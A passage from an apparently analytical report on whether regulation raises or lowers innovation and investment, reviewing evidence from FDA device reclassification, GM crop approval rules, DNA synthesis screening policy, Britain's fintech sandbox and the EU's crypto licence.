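Parker Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, compared device types before and after the FDA moved them to a less regulated class. Twelve types went from Class III to Class II, which replaced clinical trials with the equivalence test. A larger group went from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998, which ended advance review. He left out moves from Class III that manufacturers had asked for, because a firm may ask when it already has a product waiting.

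Rogers used difference-in-differences with three comparison groups: device types with similar patenting and entry before the move, types that treat similar conditions, and types that the FDA moved only years later. The FDA moved daily-wear soft contact lenses to Class II, for example, but left extended-wear lenses in Class III. That decision took about ten years, largely because the evidence the FDA needed was in manufacturers' confidential applications. Delays like this make it less likely that the FDA acted just as a technology was about to take off.

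The table gives his preferred estimates, which use the first comparison group. Each count is a yearly average per device type.

| | Class III to II: before | Class III to II: change | Class II to I: before | Class II to I: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.3 | +11.6 (141%) | 16.5 | +10.4 (63%), not significant |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 (316%) | no data | no data |
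| Firms submitting their first device of any kind | 0.07 | +0.42 (600%) | no data | no data |
| Established device firms new to the type | 0.28 | +1.38 (493%) | no data | no data |
| New firms filing patents | 3.9 | +6.4 (164%) | 7.5 | +5.4 (72%) |

The 600% rise in first-time firms starts from a very low base and amounts to about five extra firms a year across all 12 device types, compared with about 17 extra entries by established device firms. First-time firms made up 20% of all entrants before the moves and about 23% afterwards. Strict approval had therefore kept out established firms almost as much as new ones. The patent data show more clearly that newcomers gained more, since the increase in patenting by established firms new to a device type was small and not statistically significant.

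Inexperienced firms responded more strongly. Rogers measured experience by the total time a firm had spent waiting for FDA approvals. Submissions rose by about 850% among the least experienced quarter of firms and about 50% among the most experienced, although the least experienced started from a lower base. Few of the newcomers seem to have been part of large companies. Of 20 new spinal-implant makers that Rogers checked, only one was a subsidiary, and the median firm was founded in 2011.

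His evidence on firm size is weaker for start-ups. Patenting rose most among firms with the fewest assets, but he had asset data only for publicly listed companies, which filed roughly a quarter of the patents. The comparison therefore leaves out the privately held start-ups that venture investors fund.

The patent estimates also depend on the method. The estimated increase in patents after a move from Class III to Class II is 141% with the preferred comparison group and about 300% with either of the others. Rogers matched patents to device types by keyword, which picked up related drugs and other technologies. When he used a language model to remove patents that did not describe a device, the increase shrank by about a third in absolute terms but remained large.

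After devices moved from Class II to Class I, insurers paid about 27% less for outpatient procedures that used them. Rogers reports this fall as 32%, which is a difference in logarithms. The fall was about 13% when human coders, rather than a language model, matched devices to procedures. Moves from Class III to Class II had no clear effect on prices, but Rogers could link only three of those 12 device types to procedures.

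### Did lighter review make devices less safe?

Rogers concludes that severe adverse events did not increase. For devices moved from Class II to Class I, he estimates that hospitalizations linked to them fell by 61–71% relative to what would otherwise have happened.

The result is less reassuring for moves from Class III to Class II. Reported hospitalizations rose by about three a year per device type, from a base of 0.25. The increase was statistically significant with the preferred comparison group. With the other two groups, it was similar in size but not significant. Reported deaths also rose, though the evidence is weaker. Some of the increase could reflect more patients using the devices, but Rogers could not adjust for use because so few of the 12 types could be linked to procedures. The data therefore do not rule out a serious loss of safety.

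Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution raised a different problem in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, his discussion of an earlier version of the study at the Federal Trade Commission. He pointed out that the FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, the year many device types moved to Class I. Few reports existed before then, so similar trends in the earlier years are weak evidence of what would have happened later. The estimated fall of 1.77 hospitalizations a year is more than ten times the earlier average of 0.14, which is possible only because reports rose sharply in the comparison group after the database changed.

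The December 2025 version addresses part of this criticism by showing that serious reports from sources other than manufacturers also fell after the moves to Class I. Product recalls, which firms cannot easily hide, eventually fell by about half relative to the comparison group, but the recall data begin only in 2000.

Fiedler also called the effects on welfare "murky". Rogers had counted 20% of the market value of new patents as a gain to firms, and Fiedler asked whether that was the right share and whether it allowed for research costs. Rogers's slides for the same event put the gain from moving every Class II device to Class I at $132 billion, or 77% of the market. The current paper puts the gain at about $53 million a year for each device type moved.

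### Liability and standards in place of advance review

Rogers attributes the safety gains to patients' lawsuits taking the place of advance review. In the 1990s, FDA clearance protected many Class II devices from injury claims under state law. Class I devices had no such protection, so a firm whose product moved to Class I had more to lose from a dangerous design. But the Supreme Court weakened the protection for Class II devices in 1996, so some of this extra liability would have arisen without the FDA's decision.

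Liability gives small firms less incentive to make devices safe. Suppose a device has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million in damages, and a safety feature costing $1 million a year would halve that chance. A firm with $10 billion in assets has an expected liability of $5 million a year, so the feature saves it $2.5 million and is worth adding. A firm with $20 million in assets can pay at most $20 million, so its expected liability is only $200,000 a year. The feature would save it $100,000 a year, so it leaves the feature out.

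The evidence fits this pattern. After moves to Class I, large firms were much more likely to file patents that mentioned safety, and serious events fell less among small firms. In 2015 the FDA moved more than 200 further device types from Class II to Class I. Most of these device types already lacked protection from lawsuits, and Rogers found no significant change in safety.

The number of new firms filing patents nearly doubled within two years of the 2015 moves, compared with a statistically insignificant 13.7% rise in the two years after the 1990s moves. Rogers suggests that removing review without adding liability may encourage more innovation. Liability may therefore deter new firms as well as discipline them. He proposes that small firms carry liability insurance, so that insurers would charge more for dangerous products. In the example above, the premium would be about $2.5 million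 a year with the safety feature and $5 million without it, so the small firm would add the feature. But paying $3.5 million a year for the insurance and the feature together could keep it out of the market.

Liability cannot explain what happened when devices moved from Class III to Class II, because those devices kept their legal protection. Rogers instead emphasizes standards. Once engineers know how a type of device fails, regulators can set testing and design requirements that address those failures, and a full clinical trial adds less information.

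His estimates by age support this. After a move to a lower class, the share of reported events that were serious tended to rise for young device types and fall for old ones. The break-even age was about 30 years for moves from Class III to Class II and 63 years for moves from Class II to Class I. These thresholds are rough, since in a check that used the number of serious events instead of their share, the relationship with age was only marginally significant for moves from Class III to Class II and not significant for moves from Class II to Class I.

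The FDA moved only established device types to lower classes, and it chose them because experience suggested that they were safer than others in their class. Fiedler considered the results for moves from Class III to Class II "likely not readily generalizable" for this reason, and he had some doubts about the results for moves from Class II to Class I. He still accepted that classification can have large effects on patents and entry. A new and dangerous technology has no long safety record or settled standards, and the damage it could do may exceed what any firm could pay. Rogers's estimates by age suggest that lighter review would be most likely to reduce safety for such a technology.

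Advance testing can also help buyers. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) compared device markets in the United States with those in the EU, where the rules required less testing. They found signs that the stricter American requirements gave buyers valuable information. In their model, American policy was indistinguishable from the policy with the greatest total benefit, and the EU would have gained from more testing.

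### The cost of being first

Even among firms that face the same class of rule, the first one into a market may wait longer for approval. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, studied 847 high-risk devices that firms submitted to the FDA between 1977 and 2007. The first device of its type spent 7.2 months longer under review than the first one submitted after its approval. Stern describes this as 34% longer, but that figure is a difference in logarithms and corresponds to about 40%. For new drugs, by contrast, later entrants waited longer.

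Bringing a high-risk device to market costs about $94 million. Investors in biotechnology expect a yearly return of 11.5%, so a 7.2-month delay that ties up that sum costs about $6.5 million. Stern estimates the cost at $6.7 million or more, about 7% of the $94 million. Device companies also earn much of their revenue in a product's first few years, and she estimates that the delay could cost a pioneer about 8% of its lifetime sales.

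Approval rules also protect the first firms to win approval. These firms had the market to themselves for an average of 3.8 years before the FDA approved a second device, partly because rivals had to go through the same process.

The delay seems to come from being first in a new FDA category rather than from unfamiliar technology. The FDA approved the first implantable defibrillator, a device that corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. When it later put redesigned defibrillators into new categories, the first device in each category again faced a delay, although reviewers already knew how defibrillators worked. Across eight groups of heart devices, Stern found that being first in a new category added five to seven months, while being the first device with a given function had no effect distinguishable from chance.

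Stern attributes much of the delay to uncertainty about what an application should contain. Drug-coated stents, which hold arteries open, first came to the FDA in 2002, but the agency did not publish guidance on how it would judge them until 2008, by which time it had approved four. She examined four guidance documents covering nine categories of heart device and found that approval times fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, after publication. For drug-coated stents, the average fell from 15.4 months to 8.8.

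The comparison covers only 49 devices before guidance and 15 after. The FDA also wrote the guidance after several approvals, when its reviewers had more experience, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Applications still under review when Stern collected her data could also be missing from the later group, which would make approvals after guidance look faster than they were. Still, the result fits the argument that unclear rules hurt investors as well as strict ones, since the guidance did not remove the need for clinical evidence.

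Small makers of heart devices were less likely to be first to enter a market. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, Stern (2017) finds that the share of financially constrained firms was 25–52% lower among pioneers than among later entrants, depending on the definition of a constrained firm. Stern calls this consistent with delay costing such firms relatively more. But pioneers may also need research laboratories and links to hospitals that small firms lack, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these needs from those of the approval process.

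### Did the rules change venture funding?

None of these studies measures venture funding, and the most direct claims about devices come from the industry. The Gray Sheet's *Industry Survey* (2011) reported that 42% of American venture firms expected to cut their investment in devices over the next three years because of the FDA. According to the trade magazine ODT, the survey covered more than 150 firms and came from a coalition of the National Venture Capital Association, the investors' trade body. The firms named the FDA as the most important factor, but also cited the financial climate and doubts about whether insurers would pay for new products. Investors who wanted lighter rules had a reason to blame the regulator, and the survey recorded expected cuts rather than actual ones.

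Fortune (2011) reported a 10% fall in early-stage device investment since 2007, and a data provider's research director said that other industries had not seen the same steady decline. This contrast makes the financial crisis a less likely explanation, but it does not show that the FDA was responsible, because insurers' decisions affect device makers more than they affect most other firms.

European evidence has long had a similar weakness. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of the EU's device rules, reports that until recently the claim that delays under the Medical Device Regulation reduce innovation rested on what firms said about themselves. The review describes a new economic model in which slow certification uses up patent life. The model predicts that three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU by about 13%,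 but nobody has yet observed firms responding this way.

The best direct evidence on venture funding concerns drugs, and it suggests an increase in funding. In 2000 the EU began to offer special status to drugs for diseases that affect fewer than five people in 10,000. A committee reviews whether each drug is medically plausible, and firms whose drugs qualify get help with trials, lower fees and ten years of market exclusivity instead of eight. *Moving Beyond the Valley of Death* (Kim, Chatterjee and Higgins, 2018) compared investment in fields related to human drugs with investment in other life-science fields, such as laboratory equipment and animal biotechnology, from 1989 to 2011.

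After the law, investments in the drug-related fields were 3.7 to 5 percentage points more likely to go to early-stage firms. The average across the sample was 21%. (The paper gives the increase in "percent", but its method yields percentage points.) Among European start-ups, the shift came mainly from American investors, who had retreated most after the GDPR. Kim and colleagues argue that the committee's review gave distant investors information that local ones could already get through their contacts. Early-stage rounds also had fewer investors afterwards, as one would expect if investors had less need of a second opinion.

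These results describe where investors put their money more than how much they invested. The amount raised in early rounds did not change significantly, while late rounds grew by about $1.2 million. The paper's figure of roughly 2,000 additional early-stage investments seems to come from applying the effect to all 44,867 investments in the sample, including those made before the law, and it counts each investor in a round separately. The law also combined a review with financial rewards, so the study cannot show whether the review alone would have attracted investors. Firms also chose to apply for the status, whereas a device maker has to pass the FDA's review before it can sell anything.

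## What did rules on genetic engineering do to biotechnology firms?

Rules on genetic engineering probably pushed crop research out of Europe and made some small markets unprofitable for developers of genetically modified (GM) crops. They seem to explain only a small part of the mergers that concentrated the seed industry. In a few places, clear rules may have helped firms settle and raise money. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on medical devices, where the FDA changed the rules for some products and left similar ones alone.

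### Recombinant DNA in Massachusetts and Germany

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have combined from different sources, for example by putting a human gene into a bacterium. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that banned a few such experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of laboratory containment, from ordinary precautions to sealed high-security facilities. Only institutions that took NIH money had to comply. Companies could choose whether to follow the guidelines, and Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 but passed none.

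The guidelines affected which route to a product was quickest. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert took its work on the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory because the work required the highest containment level. Genentech, a start-up near San Francisco, built its insulin gene from chemicals, which the guidelines restricted less than genes copied from human cells. Genentech made human insulin first, and the FDA approved the product, made by Eli Lilly, in 1982. But Genentech's scientific partners specialized in making DNA chemically, so they might have chosen that route anyway.

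Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, went further than the NIH. Its council halted the higher-risk experiments in July 1976, asked a panel of residents to study them, and in February 1977 passed the country's first local law on recombinant DNA. The ordinance applied the NIH guidelines to everyone in the city, and in 1981 the council revised it to deal with companies. Biogen, which Gilbert and the MIT biologist Phillip Sharp helped found in 1978, opened laboratories there in 1982. Supporters of the ordinance argue that it attracted firms like Biogen because they knew what the city would allow. Genetics Institute, another start-up with Harvard founders, gave up a site in neighbouring Somerville after residents objected, which offers some support for this argument.

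Two cities are too few to test whether regulatory certainty attracts firms. Biogen set up first in Geneva, although Cambridge already had its ordinance. Its later move to Cambridge is consistent with the argument about certainty, since the council had just written rules for companies, but it is equally consistent with the founders wanting laboratories near their universities. These explanations are hard to separate because there is no comparable city with the same universities and no ordinance.

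The German chemical company Hoechst applied in 1984 to make insulin with GM bacteria in Frankfurt, but in November 1989 a court in the state of Hesse ruled that such plants could not operate until parliament passed a law allowing them. The Genetic Engineering Act took effect in July 1990, but its permit procedures were slow. Hoechst began production only in 1998, 16 years after the FDA approved Eli Lilly's version.

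Parliament eased the act in 1993, and the number of German biotechnology companies rose from under 100 in the mid-1990s to more than 300 in 2000. But other things changed too. In 1995 the federal government launched BioRegio, a contest that gave public money to the best regional clusters, and in 1997 Frankfurt opened a stock market for young growth companies. German companies had also been investing abroad long before the act. Hoechst committed about $70 million to molecular biology at Massachusetts General Hospital in 1981, when American science in the field was well ahead. The insulin plant is good evidence that legal delays held one company back for years, but we can't infer much from it about how much German investment the rules prevented.

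### What it costs to approve a GM crop

The developer of a GM crop in the United States may have to satisfy three agencies. The Department of Agriculture decides whether the plant could become a pest, the Environmental Protection Agency reviews any pesticide the plant makes, and the FDA oversees its use as food and feed. The economist Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues estimated in 2006 that compliance cost $7 million to $15 million for a type of insect-resistant corn. Gregory Jaffe of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, studied petitions to the Department of Agriculture between 1994 and 2004 and found that the average decision time rose from 5.9 months in the first five years to 13.9 months in the last five.

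A developer can easily recover these costs on a big crop but hardly at all on a small one. Suppose it earns $10 an acre from farmers who plant its variety. It could earn back $15 million in one year from 1.5 million acres, less than 2% of American corn land. Hawaii grows papaya on a few thousand acres at most, so a papaya developer would need several centuries. A university, Cornell, won approval for a virus-resistant papaya in 1996. Companies have succeeded mostly with GM corn, soybeans and cotton.

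Delay may matter more than regulatory costs. Bayer, Norton and Falck-Zepeda (2010) modelled a virus-resistant tomato in the Philippines and found that quadrupling its regulatory costs would reduce the project's net value by 7%, while a three-year delay would reduce it by 93%. The second figure looks too large to come from waiting alone. At the study's 5% discount rate, earning the same profits three years later would reduce their value by only about 14%, so the rest probably comes from other assumptions, such as sales permanently lost to the delay.

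### Did approval costs cause the seed mergers?

The number of independent agricultural biotechnology companies fell from about 600 in 1996 to 250 in 2006, and Monsanto bought at least 25 between 1998 and 2007. Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, cites a finding by King and Schimmelpfennig that from 1998 six firms (Dow, DuPont, Monsanto, BASF, Bayer and Syngenta) ran more than 80% of American field trials of GM crops. Later mergers have reduced the six to four.

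The same six firms held only a little over 40% of the private sector's agricultural biotechnology patents by 2002. The gap between their shares of trials and patents could arise because small firms invent things and large firms take them through approval, or because large firms have the land, seed varieties and sales networks that a crop needs.

Sheldon offers a way to judge how much approval costs could have done. In a simple model of competition, each firm must spend a sunk cost $\sigma$, money it cannot get back, before it can sell anything. If customers spend $S$ in total, the number of firms the market can support is

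$$N = \sqrt{S/\sigma}.$$

Monsanto spent about $65 million developing its herbicide-tolerant soybeans. If that is a typical sunk cost, adding $15 million for approval cuts the number of firms in the model by about 10%. For the number to fall from 600 to 250, the sunk cost would have to rise almost sixfold, to about $375 million. The calculation is crude, because the model treats all firms as identical, leaves out the effect of approval delays and assumes that every firm wants to sell its own seed, when many of the 600 only did research for larger companies. Even so, the approval costs that Kalaitzandonakes estimated look far too small to explain the whole decline.

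Sheldon thinks research spending is a more likely reason that the market has room for only a few firms. Firms choose how much to spend on research, and when a market grows they may spend more to outdo each other, so the larger market still supports only a few. American biotechnology companies spent 71.4% of their sales on research between 1996 and 2000, compared with 10.5% in the drug industry. In Sheldon's account, strict approval permanently adds to sunk costs and also favours firms that already have experience with regulators, although that advantage should fade.

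The timing of mergers also suggests that slower approvals were not the main cause of consolidation. In the data Sheldon cites, mergers among firms working on the five main GM crops rose through the late 1990s to 22 in 2000, the last year covered, before most of the slowdown in approvals that Jaffe measured. Farm chemicals also consolidated about as much as seeds, although only seeds needed GM approvals. Between 2000 and 2009, the four largest firms' share rose from 32.5% to 53.9% of the world seed and biotechnology market and from 41% to 62.5% of the agricultural chemicals market, an increase of about 21 points in each. Chemicals are an imperfect comparison, because they face costly approvals of their own and some of the same companies lead both markets.

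Heisey and Schimmelpfennig (2006), in *Regulation and the Structure of Biotechnology Industries*, reached a similar judgement earlier. They accept that approval costs could drive out small firms but think other costs and revenues more likely explain the consolidation up to that point. They also warn that firms influence the rules. Large agricultural biotechnology firms with higher sales or research budgets tended, if only roughly, to spend more on lobbying and campaign contributions. If large firms help to write demanding rules, concentration can lead to strict rules, and a simple correlation between the two would exaggerate the effect of the rules.

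### Europe's approval freeze

From October 1998 to May 2004 the EU approved no new GM crops. Several governments refused to approve any until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing them. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2003 that the number of field trials in the EU had fallen by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001. Over the same years the number of trial sites authorized by American regulators rose by 22%, from 4,781 to 5,831. European trials therefore fell by roughly 80% relative to American ones, though the European figure is for notifications and the American one is for sites. About 60% of the companies that replied to a survey for the same report said they had cancelled GM research projects in the previous four years.

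This is the clearest sign in any of these episodes that a rule reduced research, because the fall was very large and began when approvals stopped. But consumers turned against GM food at the same time. British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products in 1999, and governments blocked approvals largely because voters disliked the technology. A company that expected no buyers would have cut its trials even without the freeze.

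Later events suggest that demand mattered a great deal. Research did not return to its old level when approvals resumed. In 2010 the EU approved a starch potato called Amflora, after its German developer, BASF, had waited about 13 years. Two years later BASF moved the headquarters of its plant science business to North Carolina, and blamed a lack of acceptance among European consumers, farmers and politicians.

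American trials declined too, with the number of authorized sites halving between 2001 and 2003. American farmers export much of their crop, so a variety that Europe refuses to import is worth less to them. If the freeze caused some of this decline, a comparison with the United States through 2003 would understate the harm to research.

### Argentina's exemption for gene-edited crops

Gene editing changes an organism's DNA at a chosen place, often without adding a gene from another species. In 2015 Argentina became the first country to set criteria for deciding whether the results count as GM organisms. The regulator judges each plant that a developer submits. If it decides that the plant is not a GM organism, the developer skips the GM approval process and only has to register the plant as a new variety. According to *Genomic Editing*, a review of the country's rules, Argentina extended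 the system to animals and microbes in 2019 and simplified it in 2021.

In *Gene Editing Regulation and Innovation Economics* (2020), Whelan, Gutti and Lema compared the products that passed through the new system with the GM products Argentina had approved since 1996. The first group includes a few products of recent breeding techniques other than gene editing, and excludes any that the regulator classed as GM.

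| | GM products | Gene-edited and similar products |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 23 years | 3 years |
| Main developers | Multinationals, the only successful applicants for the first two decades | Local small firms and research institutes (about half), then foreign small firms |
| Largest single developer | One multinational, with 40% of GM crops | A public research institute, with 23% of applications |
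| Typical products | Herbicide-tolerant or insect-resistant soybeans, maize and cotton | A wider range of crops and traits, plus animals and microbes |

More developers applied under the new rule in three years than had won approval for a GM product in 23 years. The new products were arriving much faster than GM products had in their early years. Whelan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary but think the exemption is already stimulating local innovation.

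The comparison cannot separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the technique. The main gene-editing tool, CRISPR, is cheap and quick, whereas GM crops started in the 1990s, when few laboratories could make them. A poor country's research institute might have done far more gene editing than genetic modification under any rule. Isolating the effect of the exemption would require a comparison with a place that had the same tools but regulated gene-edited organisms as GM organisms. The EU was such a place after its highest court ruled in 2018 that GM law covered gene-edited organisms, but Whelan and colleagues did not make that comparison.

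The counts are also not quite comparable. A GM approval covers a finished crop, but developers can ask the Argentine regulator for a preliminary opinion on a project that is still under way, and many do. Some of those projects will never become products. Whelan and colleagues think developers use these opinions to attract funding once they can estimate their regulatory costs. If so, an early answer from a regulator helps investors as guidance documents helped the makers of heart devices. Two of the three authors worked in the government's biotechnology office, which has an interest in the rule's success.

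A later source makes a stronger claim with less support. In slides for an agriculture conference, Lema (2023) reported that most of the firms had started after, or because of, local or regional rules, and that few had failed. The slides don't separate the firms that started because of the rules from those that only started after them, which is a very different finding. Lema adds that European and Chinese policies also influence which products the firms develop. This is to be expected, because the country exports so much of its harvest and an exemption at home is worth less if the main customers abroad do not recognize it.

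Better tests are becoming possible. Eight other Latin American countries had adopted similar rules by 2020, at different times, so researchers could compare early adopters with late ones. On 17 June 2026 the EU's parliament adopted a law that splits plants made with the new techniques into two categories (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026). Plants in the second category stay under the GM rules. Those in the first, with changes that conventional breeding could also produce, are treated much like ordinary crops (ISAAA, *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*, 2026). Researchers will be able to compare investment in the two categories within the same countries. They will have to allow for firms that redesign a plant to fit the first category, which would make the exemption seem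 to raise investment more than it does.

### A market for screening DNA orders

Biologists buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. Some of these companies screen orders by checking each sequence against those of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking who the customer is. A company can build its own screening system or pay another firm for one. A legal duty to screen could therefore create customers for safety suppliers, much as the GDPR did for sellers of privacy software.

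American policy on nucleic acid screening has changed direction repeatedly. The government published voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, and the Biden administration then made screening a condition of federal research money, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In May 2025 an executive order told agencies to revise or replace the resulting framework. The replacement came 18 months later, on 5 November 2026. Before then, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that reversals between administrations could undermine the market incentives for companies to adopt screening. Investors in screening start-ups had good reason to wait during those months, since nobody knew whether the start-ups' customers would have to buy screening.

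A new US policy requires anyone who receives federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, describes the terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Approved suppliers must send orders through a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers' identities and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines that make DNA also need a verified screener's authorization for each job, except for limited offline use. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

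Several of these terms should help screening firms. Each order brings repeat business, and the benchtop machines add customers beyond the synthesis companies. Verification could also help good screeners stand out. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* points out that the system had until now relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves. Careful screeners therefore had little way to show buyers that they were better than careless ones.

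The duty applies only to buyers with federal money, which may divide the market. Suppose that meeting the terms costs a synthesis company $300,000 a year and that it earns 10 cents on each dollar of sales. It would need $3 million a year in sales to federally funded laboratories to cover that cost. A company that sells them only $1 million a year would do better to serve only private customers. Larger suppliers would then take over the federally funded business, making that part of the market more concentrated even if no company closed.

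Large suppliers want the rule to go further. NTI reports that major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation to cover the whole domestic market. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell, in *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, describes a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 that would have the Secretary of Commerce require all gene synthesis providers to screen. The House also has a bill. Companies that already screen would no longer have to compete with rivals that save money by not screening. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, an opinion piece from a Washington think tank, presents this as a competitive advantage for compliant firms. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes some of the policy's momentum to industry support but lists regulatory capture,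 in which companies bend a rule to suit themselves, as a risk. The companies' support doesn't prove either motive, because the same rule could both end unfair competition and burden small rivals.

The EU is further behind. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act, whose first annex lists synthetic sequences that would become subject to controls and tracing (EESC, 2026). The Commission argues that national screening rules differ or do not exist. By mid-June 2026 health ministers had held only a first debate on the act, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. The proposal also includes simpler procedures, support for manufacturing and easier access to finance (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). If investment in European biotechnology rises after the act passes, economists will have trouble separating the effects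 of its rules from those of its support for industry, as they did with Germany in the 1990s, when lighter rules and public money arrived together.

There is no public count of investment in DNA screening firms comparable to the counts of privacy vendors, so it is not yet possible to tell whether the American policy has attracted investment. Non-profits have done much of the work on screening so far. Tessa Alexanian, who built a free, open-source screening tool, now runs the DNA programme at the non-profit Sentinel Bio. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets a target for 2030 of more than 80% of DNA providers screening both orders and customers, while keeping costs low for legitimate buyers. Low costs help laboratories and small synthesis companies, but a commercial screener has to charge for something that customers can partly get free.

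The small number of customers also limits the market. If 300 synthesis companies each paid $100,000 a year for screening, the screening industry would earn $30 million, about 6% of the revenue that OneTrust alone projected for 2024. The customer count and price are invented, but the two markets do differ greatly in size, because almost every company in Europe holds personal data and very few make DNA. Hopkins recommends that the government use federal purchasing to expand the American screening industry. Because screening firms have so few buyers, public contracts and donations may matter more to them than venture capital.

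## Where has regulation raised investment?

Regulation has probably raised investment in a few cases, most clearly where a licence helped investors judge firms they knew little about. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) makes the much broader claim that "investment flows toward regulated markets, not away from them". The evidence for that claim from British financial start-ups, crypto firms and online safety companies is mixed.

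### Britain's sandbox for financial start-ups

A regulatory sandbox lets firms test a product on real customers under a regulator's supervision, without some of the usual rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) created the first one in 2015, and by 2021 there were 73 in 57 countries. Firms apply to the FCA, which admits those it selects one group, or cohort, at a time.

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering the British sandbox and were 50% more likely to raise any. They were also more likely to survive and filed more patents.

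The FCA may admit promising firms to its sandbox that would have raised more money anyway. To account for this, Cornelli and colleagues compared firms that had already entered with firms that entered later. A firm that will enter in 2019 is a reasonable comparison for one that entered in 2016, because the FCA chose both. Suppose the early entrant's yearly funding rises from £1 million to £1.3 million, while the later entrant's rises from £1 million to £1.13 million before it enters. The estimated effect is 15%, since 1.3 is 15% above 1.13. This method removes lasting differences between the firms the FCA admits and those it does not, but it does not remove differences in timing. If firms apply just as they are getting ready to raise money, funding will rise after entry even if the sandbox has no effect.

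Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same sandbox and found no gain in fundraising after entry. They matched 38 sandbox start-ups with 38 others of the same age and industry. The sandbox firms were about 5 percentage points more likely to raise money in any quarter, but they had this advantage before they entered. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the sandbox selects better firms and does little to improve them. Comparing sandbox firms only with each other, which is close to Cornelli and colleagues' approach, gave similar results.

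The two studies differ by more than chance would easily explain. Hellmann and colleagues' sandbox firms raised money in 19.6% of quarters before entry and 16.2% afterwards. A 50% increase would have raised the first figure by 10 points, to about 29%, but their margin of error allows a rise of only about 6. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that the statistical models explain part of the difference, because Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entry vary with a firm's characteristics. The main estimate in such a model can describe one type of firm instead of the average one. The 15% gain is therefore plausible but uncertain.

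Hellmann and colleagues did find benefits for other firms. After a company entered the sandbox, more start-ups opened in its industry two to three quarters later, and more of them raised money a year later. One reason may be that firms could see from the FCA's decisions what it would accept. For example, the FCA agreed with an early crowdfunding platform that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, so later platforms could expect to do the same. But a boom in an industry would also lead more firms to open and more to enter the sandbox, so the sandbox may not have caused the increase.

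A sandbox relaxes rules. Even if Cornelli and colleagues are right, its success would show that start-ups in a heavily regulated industry benefit from help with the rules, not that stricter rules attract money.

### The EU's crypto licence

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) is a stricter test. Since December 2024, it has required firms that exchange or hold crypto-assets for customers to have a licence and meet rules on governance, disclosure and financial reserves. A licence from one member state is valid in all of them. Firms already operating under national rules had until 1 July 2026 at the latest to get one.

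Soares (2026), in *The impact of markets in crypto-assets regulation on venture capital funding*, compared European start-ups that MiCA covers, such as exchanges, with similar firms in California, Hong Kong and Singapore from 2021 to mid-2025. Quarterly venture funding rose by 7% to 9% relative to the comparison group. Late-stage funding rose by 14% to 17%, and early-stage funding did not change significantly.

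This is a master's thesis, and its estimates are small for such uneven data. The places it compares Europe with were also changing their rules. Hong Kong began licensing exchanges in June 2023, and in the same month the US securities regulator sued Coinbase, an exchange founded in San Francisco. If the lawsuit made investors wary of Californian crypto firms, Europe would look better by comparison even if MiCA had no effect. The data end about six months after MiCA's licensing rules took effect, and a year before the last unlicensed firms had to leave.

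A licence with a fixed cost and benefits that grow with firm size would produce the difference between late and early rounds. Suppose a licence costs €500,000 a year and access to the whole EU raises a firm's profit by 10%. A firm with €20 million in profit gains €1.5 million after paying for the licence, while a firm with €1 million loses €400,000. The break-even point is €5 million. Firms in late rounds are usually larger, so a law that raises only their funding favours established firms over newcomers, even if total investment grows.

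Many firms did not get a licence. *Europe's Crypto Reset Is Underway as Venga Joins the First Wave* (Turner, 2026) reports that the number of crypto firms fell from about 3,000 registered to 244 authorised by July 2026. That drop overstates the loss of real businesses. As Hogan Lovells' *As MiCA's transitional periods expires, Europe's crypto market faces a reckoning* explains, the 3,000 is an industry estimate for 2024, and more than 1,400 of those firms were in Poland alone. Firms that registered in several countries may also have been counted more than once. Even Binance, the world's largest exchange, was winding down its EU services.

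The firms that left had to stop serving customers in the EU, and some of those customers will move to the licensed firms. Investors may therefore have put more into late rounds because they expected less competition, not because they thought the firms were better. The overall market was also weak. Coincub, a crypto research company, says in its *Europe Crypto Report 2025* (2025) that venture funding for European crypto start-ups has not recovered and that MiCA imposes compliance costs many start-ups cannot afford. This does not contradict Soares, because European funding can stay low and still do better than funding elsewhere.

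### New York's crypto licence

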